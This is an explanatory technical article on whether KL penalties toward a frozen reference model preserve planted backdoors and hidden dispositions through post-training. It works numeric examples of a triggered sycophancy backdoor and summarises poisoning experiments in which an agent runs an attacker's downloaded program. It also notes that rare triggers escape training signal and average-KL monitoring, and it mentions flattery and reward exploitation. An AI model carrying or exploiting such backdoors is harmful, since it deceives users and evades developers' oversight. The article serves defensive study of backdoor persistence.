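# Does a KL penalty toward a reference model preserve its backdoors and hidden dispositions?

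## What is a reference model, and why are models held close to one?

A reference model is a frozen earlier version of a language model that developers compare the model with as they train it further. The training raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward, but it subtracts from that reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the reference. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use it to preserve the reference model's fluency and skills. However, the reference model may also have unwanted behaviour, such as a planted backdoor or a harmful tendency that arose unintentionally and has gone unnoticed. The KL penalty discourages departures from that behaviour too.

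### The stages of training

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through later training stages, answered in two sentences.

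Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those later stages. It trains the model to imitate example responses, about a million in the Tülu 3 recipe. Preference training follows. People or other models compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons to score any response. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This variant, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used to train most reasoning models. Throughout these stages, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

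| Stage | Starting point | Usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights | None |
| SFT | Base model | None |
| Preference training | SFT model | The same SFT model |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Model from the stage before, sometimes the base model | The same model, if there is a penalty at all |

In the last two rows, the reference is also the starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this as the typical arrangement, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) states it as an explicit initial condition. The policy and the reference are therefore identical at the first step, and the penalty is zero. The reference is not always the starting point, however. Lambert notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can serve as the reference,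 while *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) calls it "typically the model before post-training". Some recent recipes also end with on-policy distillation, in which a student model matches a teacher's probabilities on text the student writes, and the teacher serves as the anchor instead.

### The penalty and what it does to the best policy

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After some training the policy gives each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each response, and averages these using the policy's own probabilities as weights:

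KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging with the policy's probabilities gives the reverse KL, and averaging with the reference's gives the forward KL, which is 0.37 nats here. Reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse KL, which grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on something the reference hardly ever produces. Real models have too many possible responses to add up, so the training code samples responses from the policy and compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

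The training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response from the policy, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses, and the KL term is also averaged over the training prompts. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the KL term is weighted against the reward. When β is large, moving away from the reference improves the objective only if it adds a lot of reward.

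This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one average, that of r − β · log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log π − log(π_ref · exp(r/β)). The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that, and what remains to be minimised is a KL divergence plus a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

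π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and then rescaled. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference".

In the two-response case, suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. The probability of B rises from 10% to 23% with β = 1, to 45% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. If A and B earn the same reward, the split stays at 90 to 10 whatever β is. A response to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The reference therefore sets the relative probabilities of responses with equal reward, and how strongly it can preserve a bad behaviour depends on how that behaviour is rewarded. The formula describes perfect optimisation, which real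 training runs only approach.

### The reference inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs of better and worse responses directly. It needs no reward model, and its loss has no KL term. It still has a reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

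The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel, which is fortunate because nobody could compute them. For a better response y_w and a worse one y_l, the loss becomes

−log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

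where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69) for every pair. To lower it, the policy has to favour the better response more strongly than the reference did. A policy that merely shares the reference's existing preference for the better response gets no credit for it.

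But DPO holds the model close to the reference only through the responses in the dataset, so the constraint is looser than the derivation suggests. Lambert observes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, though it lowers the worse one's more, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text that isn't in the training data.

### What the penalty is for

The most basic reason to hold a model close to a reference is to keep its language varied and readable. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or more repetitive.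 With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses. They interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

The penalty is also meant to preserve skills that the current reward does not test. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with β = 0 the objective does not include the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Some evidence links drift to forgetting. In work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert summarises in the lecture, the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. That finding is about drift in general, and a penalty is only one way to limit it.

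The reward is also often flawed. A reward model stands in for human judgement, and a policy under enough training pressure will find responses that score well without being good. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. After roughly 150,000 training samples, improvements on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, because longer exposure could lead the model to exploit them.

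All of these reasons assume that the reference is worth staying near. In the Bayesian reading, a prior helps only to the extent that it is a good one. The penalty depends only on probabilities, not on which habits of the reference a developer wants to keep or lose.

### Backdoors and hidden dispositions

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A harmless example is a cooking assistant that gives ordinary recipes but adds a line about penguins whenever the prompt contains the word "marmalade". Backdoors are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. If 93 of 100 marmalade prompts produce the penguin line, the rate is 93%. This figure means little unless we also know how often the line appears when the prompt doesn't contain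 "marmalade".

A hidden disposition is a harmful tendency that can arise without anyone planting it and that ordinary tests may miss. It has no trigger word and can affect responses to many kinds of prompts. Long-windedness is a similar but milder tendency. Lambert reports that early preference training made responses longer as a side effect, while improving rankings only marginally. Flattery is more serious. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded enthusiastically to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

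If the cooking assistant became the reference for further training, a policy that stopped mentioning penguins would depart from it. On any marmalade prompt that came up in training, the penalty would discourage this improvement just as it discourages a loss of grammar.

### How large the penalty is in practice

Published KL coefficients span three orders of magnitude, and some runs use no KL penalty at all. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives values between 0.03 and 0.1 for training with verifiable rewards. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trained a model to assist with scientific peer review, used 0.1 and a frozen reference, partly to preserve the model's existing capabilities. Coefficients tend to be much smaller in training for reasoning. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1, as did *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) on grade-school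 mathematics problems, and *Through the Valley* (2025) went down to 0.0001.

These numbers are only roughly comparable. The solution depends on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Many of these runs also use GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt and rescales the rewards within the group, so the exact solution above no longer carries over neatly. DPO coefficients are also hard to compare. The original paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) used 5 but divided the log-ratio by the length of the response. For a response of 500 tokens, the weight on the total log-ratio is therefore 5/500 = 0.01.

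The reference model is sometimes updated during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, directly from a base model for 10,400 steps, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. To keep long runs stable, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference. The penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, and the original model constrains the policy only indirectly, through the successive references.

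Many developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained without one. He attributes the change to longer training runs and to rewards that check answers, which are harder to exploit than learned rewards. Developers have also dropped the penalty for systems that act through software tools. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set its coefficient to zero when training models to work in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author of that work, explains in the lecture that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but had also lowered the reward. He also says that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3, all large Chinese models, have no KL penalty to a reference. These recipes instead limit how far the policy drifts from the recent snapshot of itself that generated the training samples.

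Researchers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites some work that omits the penalty to allow larger changes and other work that finds a well-designed one improves both reasoning and stability. *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. However, the models in that experiment started from scratch and the penalty was toward a recent snapshot, so the result provides little evidence about the value of a fixed reference. A KL penalty toward a reference remains the norm in 2026 when the reward is a learned model of human preferences.

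Setting β to zero removes the penalty, but the policy still begins as a copy of the earlier model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to settle on solutions close to the starting point, even when nothing in the objective rewards this. A backdoored model can therefore pass its backdoor to a new model both as the starting point for training and as the reference model in the penalty. If a backdoor survives training with β = 0, only the starting point can be responsible.

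## How strongly does the penalty pull toward a bad behaviour in the reference?

In the exact solution, the pull toward a backdoor depends on how likely the bad response is under the reference, how much less reward it earns than a good one, and how large β is. When the bad response earns clearly less reward, very little of the backdoor behaviour remains at the values of β that developers publish. Much more of it remains when both responses earn the same reward. The backdoor also tends to survive when its trigger never appears in training, but in that case the penalty doesn't directly preserve it.

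### The odds on a triggered prompt

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that normally answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt opens with a particular phrase, the model instead agrees with the user's wrong answer, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. The paper reports an attack success rate near 100% for a working backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary prompts is unchanged, at about 88% for these models, so testing only ordinary prompts will not reveal the backdoor.

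Suppose a developer uses such a model as both the starting point and the reference, and that the trigger does appear in some training prompts. On those prompts the reference answers "Quito" with probability 0.99 and "Lima" with probability 0.01, so the odds of bad to good are 99 to 1. Let Δ be the reward gap, meaning the reward for the good response minus the reward for the bad one. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels the normalising constant Z(x) and leaves

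odds of bad to good at the optimum = 99 · exp(−Δ/β)

Turning the odds back into probabilities gives the share of triggered prompts on which the fully trained policy still answers "Quito":

| Reward gap Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 89% | 97% |
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

With a reward of 1 for the right capital and 0 for the wrong one, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability of the bad response from nearly zero to 40%. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the reward difference Δ divided by β. The reference favours the bad response by 99 to 1, which is ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, and the reward subtracts Δ/β nats from that. At β = 0.22 the two are equal, so both responses are equally likely. Reducing the bad response to 1% requires another 4.6 nats, and reducing it to one in a million requires 18.4 in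 total.

At the smaller coefficients common in training for reasoning, the reward easily outweighs the penalty. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, a reward gap of 0.01 reduces the bad response's probability to 0.5%. GRPO also widens the gap when nearly every response is bad, because it divides rewards by their spread within the group, which is then small. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for large groups, by which a gap of 1 grows to about 10 at the starting point of this example.

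No finite reward reduces the probability to zero, since the exponential is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. The paper presents this as a benefit because it stops a model from collapsing onto a handful of outputs, but it applies to unwanted outputs too. Only an infinitely negative reward would remove a response completely. Korbak and colleagues describe the equivalent for a dialogue system that must never curse, where they delete from the reference distribution every response that contains a curse and rescale the rest.

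The bottom row of the table is the most worrying, because the two responses can easily earn the same reward. A reward for politeness or formatting is the same whether the answer is Lima or Quito, and a program with a planted security flaw can pass the same tests as a sound one. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that equal rewards are common when a program checks the answers, and that lowering β then doesn't make the responses that are unlikely under the reference any more likely relative to others with the same reward. Their concern is diversity among correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour in the reference.

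Many graders fall between these cases. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the backdoor remains on 40% of triggered prompts instead of 0.5%. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO without a penalty, a noisy grader that is better than chance slows training but leads to the same end point as a perfect one. With a penalty, the grader's errors also change the end point.

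A reward can even favour the bad response. Human raters who enjoy agreement might prefer the model that goes along with Quito. In that case the penalty limits the bad behaviour, since any β above zero keeps the policy from giving the bad response every time. But this helps little when the reference already gives it 99% of the time.

### How the pull changes during training

The odds formula describes where training ends. To follow the penalty along the way, let p be the policy's probability of the bad response on a triggered prompt and q the reference's, so q = 0.99. It is easier to work with log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1−p)), because a network produces its probabilities from scores on a logarithmic scale. The reference's log-odds, ℓ_ref, are 4.6. The reverse KL on this prompt is

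p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−q))

Its slope with respect to p works out to ℓ − ℓ_ref. A small change in ℓ moves p by p(1−p) times as much, so the chain rule gives the slope with respect to ℓ:

p(1−p)(ℓ − ℓ_ref)

The penalty pulls ℓ against this slope with a strength of β times the slope's size. The factor ℓ − ℓ_ref grows in size as the policy moves away from the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the pull is zero and the penalty does not resist the first step away from the backdoor. The pull then grows, peaks when p is about 0.4, and fades as p(1−p) shrinks toward zero.

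Forward KL, which averages over the reference's responses, has a simpler slope. The same steps give

p − q

This is also zero at the start. But as the policy abandons the bad response, the slope approaches −0.99 and stays there.

The reward pushes in the opposite direction, with a force of Δ · p(1−p). The next table compares the three forces for a reward gap of 1. Multiplying the KL columns by β gives the actual pull.

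| Policy's probability of the bad response | Push from the reward | Pull from reverse KL, before multiplying by β | Pull from forward KL, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Under reverse KL, the reward's push away from the bad response and the penalty's pull toward it both contain the factor p(1−p), so both shrink as the bad response becomes rare. The factor cancels, and they balance where Δ = β(ℓ_ref − ℓ), which is the odds formula again. Under forward KL only the reward's push shrinks this way, so the balance point is different. For Δ = 1 the bad response keeps a probability of 9.9% at β = 0.1, 20% at β = 0.2 and 49% at β = 0.5. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives an upper limit for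 forward KL, which is that the total probability left on all options except the best is at most β/Δ times the total the reference gave those options.

So forward KL preserves less of the bad behaviour than reverse KL at large β, and more at small β. The two cross near β = 0.16 in this example, and most published coefficients are smaller than that. At β = 0.001, forward KL leaves the bad response on about one triggered prompt in 1,000, while at the reverse KL optimum the probability of the bad response has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point.

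The fading also matters if the policy and the reference already differ when reinforcement learning starts. A developer might use supervised fine-tuning to reduce the backdoor to 0.1% but keep the old, backdoored model as the reference. If the reward is the same for Lima and Quito, nothing opposes the penalty, and it will bring the backdoor back. The forward KL pull is initially about 86 times as strong as the reverse KL pull. The usual setup avoids this problem because the cleaned model is both the starting policy and the reference.

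How much the reverse KL pull fades depends partly on the optimiser. Rad and colleagues study a natural-gradient flow, an idealised form of training that measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities. This removes the factor p(1−p) from the penalty's effect on the log-odds, leaving a pull of β(ℓ_ref − ℓ) that does not fade as p nears 0 or 1. They prove that if the proportions within the good and the bad responses are held fixed, any β above zero gives exactly one balance point, strictly between 0 and 1, and training settles there from any mixed starting point.

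Their model also allows for the thousands of ways a real language model can express "Lima" or "Quito". The reverse KL splits exactly into one term for the total share of bad responses, one for changes among the good responses, and one for changes among the bad. If the policy's good responses drift in ways that don't increase the reward, the penalty on good responses as a group rises, which favours the bad ones. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a drift of 2 nats among the good responses and none among the bad raises the balance point from 0.5% to about 3%.

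Even without the penalty, a strong backdoor is hard to train away, because reinforcement learning can reward a good response only after the policy has produced one. If 1 in 100 responses is good, about 92% of groups of eight contain no good response, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. In the penalty-free version of Rad and colleagues' model with a perfect grader, the bad response loses probability less than 1% as fast at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. A short run could therefore leave a backdoor almost unchanged even at β = 0.

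### Which KL the training code penalises

The objective stated in a paper is not enough to determine whether the forward or the reverse pull applies. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, but training requires the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating the estimate does not necessarily give an estimate of that gradient.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine common ways to implement the KL penalty. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) for a sampled response, which averages to the reverse KL. But if the code differentiates this estimate directly as part of the loss, the average gradient is exactly zero. A penalty implemented this way only adds noise to training, so it could not be what preserves a backdoor. Tang and Munos warn that mistakes of this sort may affect several open-source projects.

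GRPO uses a less noisy estimate, usually called K3, which adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio. Its average is also the reverse KL, but its average slope is that of the forward KL. Tang and Munos trained a policy with this estimate in a small experiment where they could compute every probability exactly, and it settled on the forward KL optimum instead of the intended reverse KL optimum. (They call the forward direction "reverse", the opposite of the naming here.) *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) likewise reports that the K3 term in popular GRPO implementations gives a biased slope for the reverse KL.

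A developer who uses GRPO in this form with a small β may therefore be using the penalty that preserves more of the bad behaviour while believing they are using the other one. In the running example, at β = 0.01, the backdoor appears on about 1% of triggered prompts, while the odds formula predicts essentially none.

However, the forward pull is steady only on average. If a policy gives the bad response on one triggered sample in 1,000, the K3 estimate contributes a pull of about 0.001 on each of the other 999 samples. On the one bad sample it contributes about 988, because that response is 990 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found gradient spikes and severe instability when it trained models with this estimator. Many trainers cap the size of each update, which would reduce such a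 spike. And if the policy never produces the bad response again, the spike never occurs. The 9.9% in the forward KL calculation is best read as the outcome with unlimited samples.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) estimates the divergence more accurately by computing it exactly for the most likely tokens at each position and sampling only the remainder. In the forward version, the most likely tokens are chosen using the reference's probabilities. On questions that a model had to answer with a search engine, switching from K3 to this method raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. With a backdoored reference, the method would also apply the pull toward "Quito" at every triggered prompt, whether or not the policy produced the word. However, the paper uses a moving average of the policy as its reference, which would weaken the original model's influence over time.

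The code also differs from the formula in that GRPO applies its penalty token by token, at the positions that the policy's own responses reach. This hardly matters for Lima and Quito, since one early token decides the answer, but it matters more for a backdoor that first appears deep inside a long program. Zhang and Ba show that a penalty on the whole sequence penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it, while a token-level penalty penalizes it only for its own. A token that steers the program away from the backdoor would therefore be penalized for little of the divergence that results.

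### When the trigger never comes up in training

So far we have assumed that the trigger appears in the training prompts. This is often unrealistic for a planted backdoor, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that nobody else would type.

The training objective is an average over training prompts. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that it splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with its own optimum. A prompt that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average. If triggered prompts never occur, neither the penalty's pull toward "Quito" nor the reward's push toward "Lima" applies to them, and a policy could answer either way without changing the objective.

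In this situation, the backdoor stays because training begins with a copy of the backdoored model and no signal corrects it. The KL penalty does not directly preserve the backdoor, and setting β to zero would not add the missing signal.

The penalty can still have an indirect effect, because the same weights produce the answers to triggered and ordinary prompts. For small changes in the weights, Zhang and Ba approximate the KL divergence as ½ · δᵀFδ, where δ is the change and F is a matrix that averages the model's sensitivity over the training prompts. Under this approximation, the penalty is zero for a change that would repair the answers to triggered prompts and leave all others alone. But such a change also doesn't increase the reward, so gradient descent doesn't move the weights in that direction.

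Most changes are less neatly separated. Training on ordinary questions about capitals also moves weights that the backdoor may rely on, which could weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or do neither. The penalty limits how far ordinary answers move, and so limits these side effects too. That would tend to protect whatever the starting model did, though the formula doesn't determine the size or direction of the effect in a given network. Backdoors have survived real training of this kind. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts that the backdoors in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments stayed active through reinforcement learning for safety.

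In theory, a rare trigger differs from an absent one because the training objective still determines the optimum on prompts that contain it. If one training prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the reward and the penalty on it are both weighted by 1/10,000. The weights cancel, so the optimum on that prompt is the same as if it made up half the data, but training reaches it much more slowly. A run over 100,000 prompts with eight responses to each would include ten triggered prompts and 80 responses to them. At the starting rate of 1 in 100, the expected number of good responses among those 80 is 0.8.

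### What it costs to remove a backdoor

The KL divergence also sets the penalty for removing the bad behaviour. If the policy never gives the bad response on a triggered prompt, it puts all its probability on an alternative that had probability 0.01 under the reference, so the reverse KL is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. The penalty is β times this. At β = 0.1, complete removal incurs a penalty of 0.46 and raises the average reward from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 0.99. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, more than twice the gain.

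This is a large divergence on the triggered prompt, but averaged over all prompts, with one in 10,000 triggered, it is only 0.00046 nats. Lambert notes that developers watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. A difference of 0.00046 nats would be too small to see on that curve. Removing the backdoor would account for less than half of an average divergence of 0.001 nats, so a run that ended at that value could have removed it, or could just as well have left it alone and changed some punctuation.

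A small average KL means that the policy resembles the reference on most prompts. A developer who suspects a backdoor is concerned with rare prompts, so they can't tell from the average whether the backdoor is present or gone.

Theoretical guarantees for this kind of training have the same limitation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) bases some of its results on policies whose average divergence stays below a fixed budget, and assumes that these policies make no response more than some constant factor likelier than it was under the reference. Removing the backdoor makes "Lima" 100 times as likely on a triggered prompt, so the constant must be at least 100 even when the budget is only 0.0005 nats. The assumption covers only prompts that can occur in training, so it places no limit on how responses change when a trigger falls outside that set.

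A near-optimal objective value also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that has learned everything else perfectly but still has the whole backdoor has a serious shortfall of 0.53 on a triggered prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, its average shortfall is only 0.00005, so a guarantee that training came within 0.0001 of the optimum would not rule out the backdoor.

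All of these averages would be different if the developer could compute them on triggered prompts alone, where a divergence of 4.6 nats would be hard to miss. But that requires knowing the trigger, and a developer who knows it can check for the behaviour by reading the model's answers.

### The reference as a prior

In the Bayesian interpretation from Korbak and colleagues, with the reference as the prior and the optimal policy as the posterior, the odds formula becomes a simple sum of log-odds:

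posterior log-odds = prior log-odds − Δ/β

The backdoored reference starts with 4.6 nats in favour of "Quito". A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 provides 10 nats of evidence against it. The same gap provides weaker evidence when β is larger, and a gap of zero provides none.

This reading extends naturally from single responses to whole patterns of behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis is that the model should always be safe, and another is that it should be safe unless the trigger is present. Both predict the same responses to prompts without the trigger, so rewarding those responses supports them equally and leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. If the reference favours "safe unless triggered" by 99 to 1, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million well-behaved answers to prompts without the trigger.

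This explains rather well why a long record of good behaviour in training is poor evidence about a backdoor. The explanation relies on the two hypotheses agreeing exactly, which they do if the backdoor changes nothing without its trigger. If the backdoor slightly changed ordinary answers, so that each example favoured "always safe" by a tenth of a percent, about 4,600 examples would be enough to cancel odds of 99 to 1.

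Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) reach a related conclusion from a different direction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor with an internal picture of the world, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition that predictor. It can only be conditioned on observations. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. Developers can condition the model on the camera showing the diamond, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief could produce the same picture by putting a screen in front of the camera. Training prompts play the role of the camera. Developers can condition on good answers to the prompts they have, which both kinds of model give.

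But the extension goes beyond what Korbak and colleagues prove. Their theorem is about probability distributions over output sequences. It includes no hypotheses about why a model gives those outputs, and the optimum for one prompt doesn't constrain the optimum for another. The theorem alone doesn't imply that training on a question about Peru will help with the same question in different words. In practice, what a network learns on one prompt does carry over to others, which is why it is useful to train on a limited set of prompts. What it learns on ordinary prompts might also carry over to triggered ones, in which case the argument from unchanged odds is too pessimistic. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether their picture of a predictor still fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict its training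 data, its behaviour on other kinds of input could be anything.

The network may also be unable to represent the posterior, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. This is a practical problem for removing a backdoor, because the ideal policy keeps every habit of the reference except one, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces exactly that. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that when the network can't represent the ideal policy and β is small, training tends toward policies that concentrate on a few rewarded outputs, since those policies are easy to represent. A developer who lowers β to remove a backdoor might then also lose much of the reference's variety.

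The Bayesian reading is most reliable on prompts that the training covers, with a reward that scores good answers above bad ones. On other prompts, what happens to the backdoor depends on how the network stores it and which weights it shares with ordinary behaviour. Two models can give identical answers on every training prompt, and so have the same KL divergence from the reference, but differ completely in what happens to the backdoor.

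## Do backdoors in a starting model survive later training?

Backdoors usually survive later training, though often in a weaker form. In published experiments, reinforcement learning on clean tasks has mostly changed the attack success rate very little. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples has lowered it more, but some backdoors hardly weakened while others disappeared. The clean data in these experiments did not contain the trigger, so training could weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of learning something else.

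### Backdoors that begin in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They pretrained models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents. Using only clean data, they then trained each model as an agent to carry out requests in a computer terminal, with SFT on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks. When the backdoor works, the agent issues a command that fetches a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

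The researchers tested two triggers in separate models. One is a string of ten rare characters that appears in a snippet of text attached to an unrelated request. The other is an ordinary file path that contains a particular company's name and appears in the user's own request. They sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one response contained the malicious command, followed in brackets by the share of all responses that contained it.

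| Trigger and model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 4B | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
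| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |

The share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries succeeds matters to an attacker who gets many attempts, and the share of all responses that contain the command matters to a user who makes one request. Comparing the two also shows that the backdoor works much more often on some prompts than on others. With the rare string, 1.8% of the 4B model's responses contain the command at the end of training. If every prompt had that chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes.

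Even the 1.8% rate is an effect of the backdoor. Models given the same training without the poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was missing.

The experiment doesn't show how much SFT weakened the backdoor, because there is no comparable measurement from before SFT. Straight after pretraining, the 4B model produced the command on only 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and 0.4% with the rare one. These figures are low because a base model has not yet learned the chat format that the test uses. The backdoor shows up once SFT teaches the format, though it may have been stronger still before SFT. A good deal of it remained after roughly 11,000 SFT updates, and DPO and GRPO then removed little or nothing.

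Each figure in the table averages three runs that differ only in their random seed, and the results vary a lot between runs. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary string, the three runs ended between 24.4% and 83.5%, so a change of a few points between stages is not worth interpreting. The 4B model's runs all ended between 87.9% and 96.7%, above every 1.7B run, which makes the effect of size fairly convincing for this trigger. For the rare string, the two models' ranges overlap.

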